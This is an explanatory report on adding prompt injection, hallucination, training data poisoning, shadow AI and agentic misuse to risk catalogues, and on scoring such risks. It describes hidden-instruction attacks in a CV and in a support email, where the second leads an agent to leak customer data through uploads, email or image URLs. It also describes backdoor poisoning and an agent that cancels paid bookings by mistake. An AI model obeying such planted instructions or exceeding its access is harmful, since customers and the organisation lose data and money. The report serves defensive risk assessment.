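# Five AI threats in an information security risk catalogue: prompt injection, hallucination, training data poisoning, shadow AI and agentic misuse

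## What is a risk catalogue, and which five AI entries are being added?

A risk catalogue is the list of threats that an organisation checks each time it assesses the risks to its information. It usually includes fire, power failure, burglary, malicious software and files sent to the wrong address. The list helps because people who assess risks from memory can easily miss a threat they have never experienced. Artificial intelligence (AI) has produced five candidates for new entries: prompt injection, hallucination, training data poisoning, shadow AI (staff use of unapproved AI tools) and agentic misuse (harm through the access of an AI system that can act). An assessor can use the same procedure for each of these as for existing threats such as laptop theft.

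### How a risk assessment runs

An assessment can start from an asset, which is anything the organisation values. For example, a sales manager's laptop holds customer contracts. The hardware is cheap to replace, so the contracts are the asset that matters. A threat is a possible cause of an unwanted event, whether deliberate or accidental. The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) divides the sources of threats into four groups: attackers, people who make mistakes, equipment or software that fails, and disasters or outages outside the organisation's control. The threat to the laptop is a thief who sees the bag on a car seat. A vulnerability is a weakness that lets a threat cause harm. In this example, one vulnerability is that the manager leaves the bag in the car, and the other is that the disk is not encrypted.

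Threat and vulnerability together make an event possible. The event needs exact wording because "a thief takes the laptop" and "a stranger reads the contracts" happen at different frequencies. Likelihood is how often the stated event is expected to occur in a stated period, usually a year. NIST splits the estimate into the chance that the event starts and the chance that it then does harm. If thieves take three laptops a year from a company, and one laptop in three has an unencrypted disk, the company should expect about one theft a year that exposes readable files. A rule against leaving laptops in cars lowers the number of thefts, while encryption lowers only the share of thefts that expose files.

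Impact is the loss if the event happens, in money, operations, legal exposure or harm to people. BSI's *Elementare Gefährdungen* (2020), the list of elementary threats from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, has an entry on stolen devices that separates the cost of replacement, the work lost in the meantime and the further damage if confidential information gets out. One of its examples is a notebook computer that disappeared from the US State Department in spring 2000. The impact depended almost entirely on whether the notebook held confidential information, which officials could not rule out, and whether it was protected against unauthorized access, which was unclear.

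Risk combines likelihood and impact, and how to turn the pair into a score is a problem of its own. A control is any measure that lowers either of them. Inherent risk is the risk before controls, and residual risk is what remains afterwards. Once the organisation knows the risk, it can treat it in four ways:

- reduce it with a control, for example by encrypting every disk;
- avoid it by giving up the activity, for example by keeping contracts off laptops altogether;
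- transfer it, wholly or in part, to an insurer or a supplier;
- accept it, which means that someone with the authority to do so knowingly decides to live with it.

NIST calls the first option mitigation, and it lists sharing a risk alongside transferring one. Transfer has limits, because an insurer can pay for the consequences of a leak but cannot make the contracts secret again. Acceptance is not limited to trivial risks. Encrypting a laptop still leaves a residual risk, since a thief may find the password on a note in the bag, and somebody has to accept that risk.

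ISO/IEC 27005 is the international guidance on managing information security risks. Its fourth edition, ISO's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), dropped the separate acceptance stage. According to PECB's *ISO/IEC 27005:2022*, a summary by a training and certification body, acceptance is now a decision about the residual risk left after treatment. The fourth edition also uses "consequence" for what NIST calls impact.

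Treatments also have costs, and a control is proportionate when the risk it removes in that deployment justifies them. This judgement is only as good as the estimates behind it. NIST cautions that risk assessments are often imprecise and that their results hold only for a time, because systems and threats change.

### Catalogue, register and two ways of finding risks

The catalogue holds the general entry, "theft of devices". The risk register records the risks that one organisation has found and scored, with their owners and controls. Its entry for the same threat might describe the theft of a sales laptop with readable contracts, expected about once a year, with the head of sales as owner and disk encryption as the control. In a later report on enterprise risk, NIST treats the register as the place to document the likelihood and impact of threat events, neither of which a catalogue needs.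 In *Information risk catalogue*, the security consultant Hinson (2024) lists more than 200 entries, including autocorrect mistakes and excavators that rip up cables, purely to prompt brainstorming, and warns that even this list is incomplete.

The assessor has to decide which threats from the catalogue belong in the organisation's risk register. NIST offers a scale that ranks threats by the source of the evidence for them. Events the organisation has itself seen rank highest, followed by those its peers or partners have seen, those a trusted source has reported or at least predicted, and those a somewhat credible source has described. The assessor can leave out threats that do not apply. For example, an organisation without a database system cannot suffer SQL injection, an attack that inserts commands into database queries. A company that runs no AI agents could likewise leave out agentic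 misuse, provided it is sure that no employee runs one privately.

ISO/IEC 27005 has two approaches to finding risks, and both produce scenarios that lead from a first cause to an unwanted consequence. In the bottom-up, asset-based approach, the assessor lists the assets, examines the threats and vulnerabilities of each in detail, and arrives at operational scenarios such as the theft from the car. This detail helps the assessor estimate likelihood and choose a treatment. Threat lists belong mainly to this approach, and the contents of Standards Australia's *AS/NZS ISO/IEC 27005:2024* (2024), the local adoption of the standard, place the examples of threats under it.

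The event-based approach starts at a higher level, with who or what could harm the organisation and for what purpose. PECB calls the results strategic scenarios and considers them suited to judging how severe the consequences would be. For the sales department, one such scenario might be that a competitor learns its prices before a tender. A stolen laptop, a bribed employee or a misaddressed email could each cause this.

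Both approaches can miss AI risks. An inventory contains only the assets that somebody has recorded, so it omits the chatbot that an employee opened in a private browser tab. A search that begins with attackers and their aims can miss a false answer that no attacker caused. NIST notes that the starting point of an analysis can bias it so that some risks go unnoticed, and that a second analysis from a different starting point helps.

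### Existing catalogues have few AI entries

BSI's list has 47 elementary threats, from fire (G 0.1) to the harmful side effects of IT-based attacks (G 0.47), with theft of devices at G 0.16. BSI last changed it on 7 December 2020, almost two years before the release of ChatGPT, and none of the 47 titles mentions AI. The American lists are in an appendix to NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), which has not been revised since. One is a long table of attacks, including the theft of unattended devices, and the other is a shorter table of eighteen accidents and failures, including earthquakes, disk errors and displays that have become unreadable with age. Neither table has an AI entry. Hinson's private list, from January 2024, does include hallucinations in AI systems, and also AI "feeding on its tail", by which Hinson means the use of dubious AI output to train further AI.

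BSI is replacing the scheme that contains its list of threats. *Grundschutz++*, a set of BSI slides hosted by the Deutscher Landkreistag (the association of German counties), gives October 2026 as the planned date for the new methodology and October 2031 as the end of certification under the old one. The slides include a step for considering risks but show no list of threats. An organisation in the old scheme may therefore work from the 2020 list for some years yet, and it will have to add the AI entries itself. BSI's risk analysis method, which builds on the elementary threats, has a section on identifying additional ones.

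A catalogue may already cover a threat that it doesn't list by name. BSI's G 0.20 covers information from unreliable sources and the wrong decisions it can lead to, which comes close to hallucination. G 0.22 covers the manipulation of information, and G 0.32 the abuse of permissions. *Cybersecurity* (2026), an article from Bern University of Applied Sciences (BFH), goes further and argues that AI creates no new categories of threat and only lets attackers automate, personalise and scale the old ones.

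That is plausible for a fraudulent email, which is still fraudulent after AI has corrected its grammar. But the argument is about attackers' use of AI, and the five proposed entries concern AI that the organisation or its staff use. Datenschutz PRAXIS's *Angriffe durch KI-Agenten* (2026), an article in a German data protection magazine, points out that companies now run AI systems that read email, evaluate documents and start workflows, and that these systems are open to attack. The broad old titles could probably cover such cases, but an assessor might not think of them, because "abuse of permissions" suggests a colleague with too many rights rather than a mail assistant.

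### The AI behind the entries

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses all the tokens so far to calculate a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the end and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. This process does not include a check that the text is true.

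The prompt is the text that the model has to continue. Besides the user's question, the prompt in a company's chatbot usually contains the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far and perhaps a whole document to be summarised. The model receives all of this as a single sequence of tokens.

The probabilities depend on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers determined by training. A training program runs through huge amounts of text and gradually adjusts the weights so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Fine-tuning is a further, shorter round of training on chosen examples, such as a company's past replies to customers.

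A retrieval store is a collection of documents. When a question comes in, software searches the store and copies matching passages into the prompt, which can change the model's answers without any training or change to its weights. An administrator can delete a false document from the store so that later answers no longer draw on it, whereas the effect of a false document in the training data persists in the weights.

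A tool is a function that the model can call, such as one that sends an email or queries a database. The model writes a request in an agreed format, then ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the prompt for the model to continue from. An LLM connected to tools like this is an agent. Datenschutz PRAXIS similarly defines an agent as a language model that independently uses tools as well as producing text.

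An AI product is thus made up of parts, and different people may be responsible for each. The *AI Security Overview* from OWASP, a non-profit software security project, distinguishes three arrangements. A customer who rents a hosted model leaves its operation to the supplier but is still responsible for the prompts, the retrieved data, the tool permissions and what happens to the output. An organisation that runs someone else's model on its own machines must also check that the model file is genuine and keep the installation secure. One that trains or adapts a model is also responsible for the training data. Many products mix all three arrangements, so OWASP advises recording responsibility for each part. "Our AI" is therefore too broad to score as a single asset in the risk register.

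### The five entries

- Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the text arrives in content that the model reads for someone else. For example, a job applicant hides a line in white type in a CV, telling the screening software to rank this candidate first.

- Hallucination is false or unsupported output that a model presents as fact, with no attacker needed. The wording can be as fluent as that of a correct answer, so the reader gets no warning. A shop's chatbot, for instance, promises a customer a right of return that the shop has never offered.

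- Training data poisoning means planting data in a training or fine-tuning set to change how the resulting model behaves. The change may be a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In an everyday version, a mail provider trains its spam filter on users' "not spam" clicks, and a spammer opens accounts to click the button on their own mailings.

- Shadow AI is the use of AI tools for work without the organisation's approval or knowledge. The employee usually means no harm and wants to get a task done. Someone in the personnel department pastes a colleague's sick note into a free chatbot, say, to draft a kind reply.

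- Agentic misuse is harm done through an agent's legitimate access. An outsider, an insider or the agent's own error can set it off. A manager asks a mail assistant to tidy the inbox, and it deletes the correspondence that the company needs for a legal dispute.

These entries overlap. A hidden instruction in an email is prompt injection, and if it causes an agent to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger, the result is agentic misuse. Older catalogues have the same problem. NIST gives the example of a server going offline, which could be caused by an outside attacker, a malicious administrator, an administrative error, a hardware fault or a power failure. An assessor can avoid counting the same loss twice by writing each scenario into the register as one line, from first cause to final loss.

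## Do all five belong in a security catalogue?

Prompt injection, training data poisoning and agentic misuse fit easily in a security catalogue alongside burglary and malicious software. Hallucination and shadow AI are harder to place because neither needs an attacker. Specialists disagree about whether a security catalogue should cover such cases, and the official texts on AI security also differ on this.

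### Five different kinds of entry

Prompt injection is an attack technique. The term describes how an attacker gets a model to obey but not what the attacker wants, which may be a better ranking for a CV or the contents of a mailbox. The assessor has to specify the attacker's goal before scoring prompt injection as a risk.

Hallucination is a failure without an attacker. Harm follows only if a person or another program relies on the false statement.

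Training data poisoning is a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker tampers with something the organisation takes in from outside. It can go unnoticed for a long time. The European standard EN 304 223, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), warns that developers who train on public data will probably discover poisoned material only after training, if at all.

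Shadow AI is a condition of the organisation. When an employee opens a free chatbot in a browser, nothing has necessarily gone wrong, but nobody has checked the tool. In risk assessment terms, that makes shadow AI closer to a vulnerability than to a threat. The event for the register would be something like "a chatbot provider receives a colleague's sick note".

Agentic misuse is an abuse of access, whoever or whatever triggers it. The *NCSC AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026), written for public bodies by Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre, calls the underlying weakness "excessive agency", meaning that an agent has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its work requires.

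All five can go in one catalogue, although a stricter one would list techniques, failures and vulnerabilities separately. A catalogue is meant to remind people what to consider, and BSI's list already includes both fire and the abuse of permissions. The distinction matters in the risk register, where each entry has to state an event.

### Attacks only, or any loss?

On the narrow view, a security catalogue lists only deliberate attacks and leaves other risks to other departments. The newest international standard comes close to this view. ISS's *ISO/IEC 27090:2026* (2026), the Serbian standards institute's record of the document, gives 14 October 2026 as the publication date and describes the subject as "security threats and compromises specific to artificial intelligence (AI) systems", which does not exclude accidents.

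The contents seem to be narrower. According to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, a guide from the consultancy IsecT, the standard covers at least a dozen types of deliberate attack, with about a page on each one's nature, consequences, detection and mitigation. They include poisoning, prompt injection, model theft and evasion, in which an attacker crafts an input so that the model misjudges it. The guide comments that the standard largely disregards insiders and accidents, such as design flaws and bugs. If so, the narrow view excludes hallucination and part of agentic misuse. An outsider who hijacks a mail assistant would count, but an employee who abuses it, or an assistant that deletes the wrong folder unprompted, would not.

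One good reason to treat attacks separately from errors is that an attacker picks the most valuable target, tries again after a failure and looks for a way round each new control, whereas a bug does none of this. Last year's attacks are therefore a poor guide to next year's, even though error rates may be fairly stable from year to year. Separating the two also limits the length of the catalogue, because if every wrong output is a security threat, then so is every software bug.

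On the broad view, anything that damages one of the three properties information security traditionally protects belongs in the catalogue, whatever its cause. Those properties are confidentiality (only authorised people can read the information), integrity (the information is correct and complete) and availability (people can use it when they need it). General security guidance has long worked this way. The sample threats in ISO/IEC 27005 carry labels for deliberate, accidental and environmental causes, and they include fire, even though most fires are accidents. Attackers are only one of NIST's four groups of threat sources.

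OWASP has applied the same reasoning to AI by including misinformation in its 2025 list of risks for LLM applications, with hallucination as a major cause. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) puts hallucination, poisoning, prompt injection and shadow AI into a single scheme of 53 threats, but does not list an agent's abuse of its access. It also criticises MITRE ATLAS, a public collection of attack methods against AI, for largely leaving out failures that involve no malice.

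An organisation can follow both ISO/IEC 27005 and ISO/IEC 27090 without contradiction. ISO/IEC 27005 helps it find information security risks of every origin, and ISO/IEC 27090 adds detail on one group of them. Problems arise only if someone mistakes the newer standard's list of attacks for a complete list of AI risks.

Defenders of the narrow view can agree that false answers do harm and still want somebody else to deal with them. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and reviews with which an organisation governs its AI. It requires a risk assessment but, as Huwyler points out, leaves the method to the organisation. The people who run a model know its error rate and can change its instructions, retrieval store or supplier, whereas a security officer can often do none of these things.

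This is a strong argument about who should own the risk, but a weaker one for leaving it out of the catalogue, because it assumes that an AI management system exists. A firm of forty people with a rented chatbot probably has none, so nobody there would be tracking the risk of false answers.

### One wrong bank account

The choice of scope can affect a decision, as a hypothetical case shows. A town council's accounts department uses an AI assistant to read suppliers' emails and enter changed bank details in the payment system. In one incident, a fraudster's email contains hidden instructions, and the assistant replaces a builder's account number with the fraudster's. In another, nobody has tampered with anything, but the assistant enters a different supplier's account number for the builder. In both incidents, the record is wrong and the builder's next payment goes to someone else.

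Suppose the council expects the fraud once every four years, losing €40,000 each time, and the innocent error twice a year, losing €3,000 each time because an honest recipient usually returns most of the money. On average, the fraud costs €10,000 a year and the error €6,000. A clerk could phone each supplier, on the number already on file, before a change takes effect. Assume these calls cost €12,000 a year in working time and catch nine in ten wrong entries of either kind.

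On the narrow view, the calls remove €9,000 of risk a year but cost €12,000, so the council rejects them. On the broad view, they remove €14,400 and are a proportionate control. The governance reply leads to a poor decision here if it results in two separate registers. The security team would count a benefit of €9,000 and the AI governance team €5,400, so neither would pay for the calls, even though they would save the council money.

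The narrow view is still right that the two events need separate estimates, because the fraudster will aim for the largest invoice and may come back, while the innocent errors fall on large and small suppliers alike. The council should give each event its own line and figures in the register, and weigh the phone calls against both. The head of accounts or an AI governance officer can own the line for the error.

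The broad view needs a limit, however. NCSC-IE's case studies include the American property marketplace Zillow, which closed its home-buying programme in 2021 after losing around $300 million. Its pricing model had failed to keep up with quick changes in the market, but nobody had altered the data, leaked anything or put a service out of action. If that is a security incident, so is every bad forecast by a human analyst. By contrast, a security catalogue plainly should cover one of NCSC-IE's invented scenarios, in which a disgruntled employee falsifies an electricity grid's consumption data so that its AI produces misleading forecasts.

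A workable rule is to include false output where it can corrupt a record, disclose information or interrupt a service that the organisation has to protect. The council's assistant meets this test, but a chatbot that gets a founding date wrong in a draft speech does not. Shadow AI meets it more easily, because a sick note on a third party's server is a loss of confidentiality whatever the motive. An agent that deletes evidence by mistake also meets it more easily. All five entries therefore belong in the catalogue, but the hallucination entry will not apply to some deployments.

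### What the official texts name

Most official texts fall between the two views. ETSI's standard EN 304 223, published in December 2025, names data poisoning and indirect prompt injection. It doesn't name hallucination, but it requires developers and operators to build systems that withstand "unexpected inputs and AI system failure" as well as attacks. It also requires them to grant an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, which covers much of agentic misuse without using the term. *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems*, a trade article from IDM, reports that ETSI planned to cover misinformation and deepfakes in a separate document, TR 104 159.

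In the United States, the draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI. It covers only cybersecurity, yet it mentions hallucination, mainly where an AI system helps to defend a network. An analyst who acts on an alert the AI invented may block the wrong machine, so the draft recommends training analysts to spot such output before they act. This ties hallucination to a security function, which is close to the rule above.

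The profile is still a draft. Comments closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST received more than 1,400, according to its *Discussion Essay* (2026). NIST's current project page, now titled *Cyber SI Profile*, gives the status as "Reviewing Comments". It uses "Super Intelligence (SI)" for what the draft called AI, including ordinary generative tools. The terms may change again, since *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) records a call for a consistent AI taxonomy.

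Article 15 of the EU AI Act is legally binding, but only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. It covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, so it addresses both unintended errors and attacks, but treats them separately. Under cybersecurity it lists data poisoning, model poisoning, inputs designed to make a model err, and attacks on confidentiality. It does not use the term prompt injection, although an injected instruction is arguably an input designed to make a model err.

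The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. The rules will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027. These systems include AI used in employment, education and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review, so software that screens job applicants can fall under the rules. For high-risk AI built into products, the rules will apply from 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, the European leasing federation.

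The table shows which of the five threats each text names. "No" means only that the text doesn't use the term. A general duty in the text may still cover the threat.

| Text | Status in December 2026 | Prompt injection | Hallucination | Training data poisoning | Shadow AI | Agentic misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27090, as summarised by ISO27001security | Published October 2026 | Yes | Not listed | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |
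| ETSI EN 304 223 | Published; launched January 2026 | Yes, indirect | No, but covers system failure | Yes | No | No, but limits permissions |
| NIST profile by Megas and colleagues | Draft, comments under review | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mentions "unapproved" AI | Yes, as excessive agency |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | No, but covers manipulated inputs | No, but requires accuracy | Yes | No | No |
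| NCSC-IE risk assessment | Published 2026 | Yes | No, but refers to AI errors | Yes | In findings and glossary, not in threat list | Yes, as excessive agency |

Poisoning is the only entry that all five texts name. This is weak evidence of how often it happens, because the texts are not independent. NCSC-IE reviewed the ETSI standard and cites OWASP's lists for its threat types, and both ETSI and Megas and colleagues refer to OWASP repeatedly. NCSC-IE was also selective about OWASP's 2025 list, with entries for excessive agency, leaked system prompts and runaway resource use but none for misinformation.

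The texts probably cover shadow AI poorly because of whom they address. ETSI places its duties mainly on developers, system operators and data custodians. When an employee uses a private chatbot account, the employer has not knowingly taken on any of these roles. The subject came up in Ireland because NCSC-IE surveyed organisations directly. Eleven of the twelve respondents were concerned about shadow use of AI, seven of them very concerned. However, the survey went to 77 people, and those already worried may have been the most likely to answer. It also measured concern, not incidents.

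### Serious threats outside the five

The five entries suit an organisation that mainly uses AI. An organisation that builds models, or lets outsiders query a model trained on its own data, needs more entries.

Model theft occurs when an intruder copies a model's weights, or when a customer sends the model many questions and trains an imitation on the answers (model extraction). The catalogue needs this entry if the organisation owns a model that a competitor would want. A company that rents a hosted model can normally rely on the supplier to prevent its theft, but should still protect any fine-tuned version of its own.

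Extraction of training data threatens the people described in that data. In model inversion, an attacker uses a model's output to reconstruct sensitive training data or infer details about it. In membership inference, the attacker learns only whether a particular record was in the training set, but that can reveal a person's diagnosis if all the training data came from patients of an addiction clinic. A useful rule of thumb from Megas and colleagues is to treat a model as being as sensitive as the data it learned from and the data it can reach in use. An organisation should add this threat to its catalogue once it trains or fine-tunes a model on personal or confidential records. Adding it becomes urgent when outsiders can query that model.

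Evasion matters wherever a model guards something, such as in a fraud filter, a malware scanner or a system that checks identity photographs, because attackers have a reason to craft inputs that the model will misjudge. Runaway use, which NCSC-IE calls unbounded consumption, matters to anyone who offers a public chatbot and pays for each request, because a flood of queries can run up a bill as well as block the service.

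Some attacks on AI need no new catalogue entry. NCSC-IE describes how attackers in 2024 exploited flaws in Ray, an open-source framework for running AI workloads, to execute their own code and steal data. An assessor can file that under software vulnerabilities, which most catalogues already include, as long as the organisation's inventory lists Ray.

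## How are likelihood and impact turned into a score?

After estimating how often an event will happen and how much it will cost, an assessor still has to compare it with the other risks in the register. The usual method ranks likelihood and impact, often from 1 to 5, and multiplies the two ranks. This is quick and works with rough estimates, but it can put a small risk above a large one. MATRA and AIVSS, two methods published in 2026, adapt scoring to AI agents but have their own weaknesses.

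NIST's risk model specifies no algorithm for combining values, so each organisation chooses its own. NIST also allows an organisation to keep different kinds of impact separate, which helps when a leak costs little money but puts a person in danger.

### A scale with five steps

The scale below is illustrative, and the complete register later in the report also uses it. Likelihood ranks represent yearly frequencies, and impact ranks represent the loss per event.

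| Rank | Likelihood | Events a year | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less than once in 20 years | Under 0.05 | Under €10,000 |
| 2 | Once in 5 to 20 years | 0.05 to under 0.2 | €10,000 to under €100,000 |
| 3 | Once in 1 to 5 years | 0.2 to under 1 | €100,000 to under €1m |
| 4 | One to ten times a year | 1 to 10 | €1m to €10m |
| 5 | More than ten times a year | Over 10 | Over €10m |

Multiplying the likelihood rank by the impact rank gives a score from 1 to 25. The town council's fraudulent change of bank details, expected once every four years at €40,000 a time, has likelihood 3 and impact 2, so it scores 6. The innocent mix-up of accounts, expected twice a year at €3,000 a time, has likelihood 4 and impact 1, so it scores 4. The fraud costs an average of €10,000 a year and the mix-up €6,000, so in this case the scores are in the right order.

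Fleming College in Canada uses a scale like this, multiplying a likelihood rank by an impact rank, both from 1 to 5. Financial losses above $3.5 million get the top impact rank. The likelihood scale shows how hard it is to draw clear boundaries. Rank 4 means "once a year" and rank 3 "once within 3-5 years", so an event expected every two years fits neither. Rank 1 means once within 25 years, with an "immediate chance" below 1%, although one event in 25 years is about 4% a year.

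### Why multiplied ranks mislead

Ranks give only an order. A runner who finishes third did not take three times as long as the winner. Nobody would multiply the words "high" and "moderate", as Krisper (2021) points out in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, but multiplying seems plausible once numbers replace the words. On the scale above, a loss at impact 5 is about a hundred times larger than one at impact 3, yet the number being multiplied rises only from 3 to 5.

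Suppose a company expects one kind of event once every two and a half years, with a loss of €300,000 each time. It rates the likelihood 3 and the impact 3, so the score is 3 × 3 = 9, and the average cost is €120,000 a year. It expects another kind of event once every 50 years, with a loss of €20 million. It rates the likelihood 1 and the impact 5, so the score is 1 × 5 = 5, but the average cost is €400,000 a year. A manager who starts with the highest score will deal with the first risk before the second, although the second costs more than three times as much on average.

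Krisper calls this risk inversion and illustrates it with oil leaks. A car that loses half a litre every week gets medium impact (2) and high frequency (3), for a score of 6. A plane that loses 100 litres every six months gets very high impact (4) and low frequency (1), for a score of 4. The plane leaks 200 litres a year. Krisper puts the car's total at about 100 litres, but half a litre a week is only 26 litres a year, so the inversion is worse than Krisper's figures suggest.

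Ranks also hide differences between risks with the same score. A risk with likelihood 3 and impact 3 scores 9 whether it costs €20,000 a year (0.2 events at €100,000) or almost €1 million (nearly one event at nearly €1 million). This problem, called range compression, makes ranks a poor basis for choosing controls. The council's phone calls to suppliers remove 90% of both the fraud and the innocent error. They cut the fraud from 0.25 to 0.025 events a year, which lowers its score from 6 to 2, and the error from 2 to 0.2 events a year, which lowers its score only from 4 to 3. Neither drop in score can be compared with the €12,000 that the calls cost.

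In the original criticism of the method, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) showed mathematically that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than one in ten randomly chosen pairs of hazards. If frequent events tend to be mild and rare ones severe, Cox found, a matrix can be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions than picking at random.

Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) tested this in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996 on twelve infections that patients could catch from blood transfusions. Frequency and severity were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81), the condition that worried Cox. The matrix still put the actual infections into the right broad order. Reversals appeared only after the researchers added four invented hazards, calculated from a curve fitted to the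 real ones. Range compression did appear in the real data, where risks in the "low" band differed by a factor of 1,000. The researchers conclude that organisations should keep the matrix but use it to inform decisions, not to determine them.

That is a fair defence of the matrix as a way to start a discussion, but it rests on twelve hazards in one field, and information security probably has the same negative correlation between likelihood and impact. Staff misaddress emails every week, while a breach that threatens the whole company is rare. Vatanpour and colleagues expect this pattern in many fields because risk management has already made the most serious events less frequent.

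One fix is to add the ranks. If every step on both scales means a tenfold increase, adding ranks has the same effect as multiplying the frequencies and losses behind them, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. According to Krisper, engineers using ISO 26262, the standard method for hazards in road vehicles, add ranks for severity, exposure and controllability, and a higher sum brings stricter safety requirements. On the five-step scale above, addition gives both of the company's risks a 6, which is better than putting them in the wrong order but still doesn't show the threefold difference between them. The scale doesn't meet the tenfold condition, because most of the likelihood steps are smaller and the top impact rank has no upper limit.

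The simpler fix is to record the actual frequency and loss and multiply them, keeping the ranks in the register as labels for sorting and colouring. NIST considers quantitative assessment the most effective basis for cost-benefit comparisons, but warns that the meaning of the results may not always be clear. For example, if the true frequency of the €20 million event could be anywhere between once in 200 years and once in 20, its average loss is between €100,000 and €1 million a year, and at the low end it is no longer the larger risk. NIST suggests giving ranges instead of single values, which would at least show the manager that the estimate is uncertain.

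An average can also mislead a company that could not survive the worst case. Krisper therefore recommends simulating many possible years and plotting the chance of losing more than any given amount, on a graph called a loss exceedance curve. If the company's two kinds of event occur independently, the chance of at least one €300,000 loss in a year is about 33%, and the chance of a €20 million loss is about 2%. A company with €5 million in reserves should worry about that 2% chance, whatever its average loss. Krisper admits that better arithmetic does not help with a risk that nobody thought of. It also still takes several years to tell whether an estimate was right.

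### MATRA scores the paths of an attack

A single likelihood rank is little help to a manager deciding where to put a control. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) works out the rank from the separate paths that an attack on an AI agent could take. The assessor first draws a diagram of the system's data flows, lists the assets, and asks the owner to rate the damage from a loss of each asset's confidentiality, integrity or availability as Low, Moderate or High. These ratings lead to scenarios such as "customer records leave the database". For each scenario, the assessor lists the objectives, all of which an attacker must achieve, and then the paths to each objective, any one of which is enough.

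The scoring has four steps:

1. Compare the attacker's capability with the skill that the path requires. The result, called capability fit, is High if the attacker is at least skilled enough (except that a moderately skilled attacker on a path of high difficulty gets only Moderate). An attacker of low capability gets Moderate on a path of moderate difficulty and Low on a path of high difficulty.
2. Estimate residual success, which is how likely the path is to work against the controls in place, and combine it with capability fit using the table below.
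3. Take the highest path within each objective, because an attacker will choose the easiest one. Then take the lowest objective for the whole scenario, because the attacker needs them all.
4. Combine that likelihood with the impact. With Low, Moderate and High as 1, 2 and 3, the score is their product, from 1 to 9.

| Capability fit | Residual success Low | Residual success Moderate | Residual success High |
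|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Moderate | Low | Moderate | High |
| High | Moderate | High | High |

Using the highest-scoring path fits what NIST calls threat shifting: attackers who meet a safeguard tend to switch to an easier path.

Van hamme and colleagues demonstrate the method on OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. In their scenario, a developer who runs a small booking platform instructs the agent through the messaging app Telegram. The agent answers customers' emails, runs commands on the developer's computer and can query the live customer database.

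In the first case, a malicious customer sends a support email with an attachment that contains hidden instructions. The attacker has two aims, to take control of the agent's behaviour and to steal other customers' data. The likelihood of the first is High and stays High because reading customers' emails is part of the agent's job. For the second, the agent can upload the data with a command-line program, email it, or put it in the web address of an image in a Telegram message, which the app fetches automatically. The impact is High because of the legal consequences of a leak, so the scenario scores 9.

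The developer could put the agent's commands in a sandbox, a closed-off environment without network access. This blocks the upload, but the email and Telegram functions run outside the sandbox. At least one path is therefore still rated High, and the score stays at 9. It falls to 3 only if the developer also limits outgoing email to approved recipients and removes or rewrites web addresses that contain encoded data in the agent's output. Every path out is then rated Low, and the lowest-rated objective determines the likelihood of the scenario.

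The second case has no attacker. The developer asks the agent to cancel all unpaid bookings older than 90 days. The agent writes a database command that omits the "unpaid" condition, so it cancels every old booking, including paid ones. Customers receive false cancellation notices and the payment software attempts refunds. The scenario again requires both a wrong command and the ability to carry it out. Van hamme and colleagues rate the first Moderate and the second High, which makes the scenario Moderate and its score 6. A read-only database role, meaning an account that can look up records but not change them, lowers the second rating to Low and the score to 3. The network sandbox would not help, because the agent has to reach the database to do its work.

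The score of 6 depends on two choices by Van hamme and colleagues. First, for accidents, they do not let the likelihood exceed the inherent chance of the error. Without that limit, the combination table would turn a Moderate chance of a wrong command and a High residual success into a High likelihood, and the score would be 9. Second, they give each scenario the highest impact found for any threat source. In their impact table, accidental damage to the database is only Moderate, and the High comes from deliberate damage. With the accident's own rating, the score would be 4 before the control and 2 after it. The read-only role is useful either way, but it also stops the agent from making the correct update that the developer wanted. The paper also suggests having a human confirm each change before the database commits it, which is more practical if the agent has to change records.

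MATRA is good at showing why a control fails. A company that bought the sandbox and considered the data leak fixed would still have left two ways for the data to get out. As an estimate of likelihood, the rule in step 3 can be too low or too high. If three independent ways out each work 30% of the time, an attacker who tries them all succeeds about 66% of the time, but the rule takes the highest path and gives 30%. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that their rule may underestimate risk when several moderate paths interact, and they advise looking at all the feasible paths as well. The rule can also overestimate risk. If taking control and getting the data out each succeed half the time, independently of each other, the whole attack succeeds only 25% of the time, but the rule takes the lowest objective and gives 50%.

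The last step also multiplies ranks, so a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance both score 3. MATRA's likelihood has no time frame, because capability fit and residual success describe how feasible an attack is, not how often anyone will try it. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) multiplies ranks from 1 to 5 to assess a hospital assistant, and its likelihood has no time frame either. Its lowest likelihood rank is for attacks that need insider access or rare conditions, and its highest is for attacks that are trivial or already seen in the field, even if they never happen to a particular clinic.

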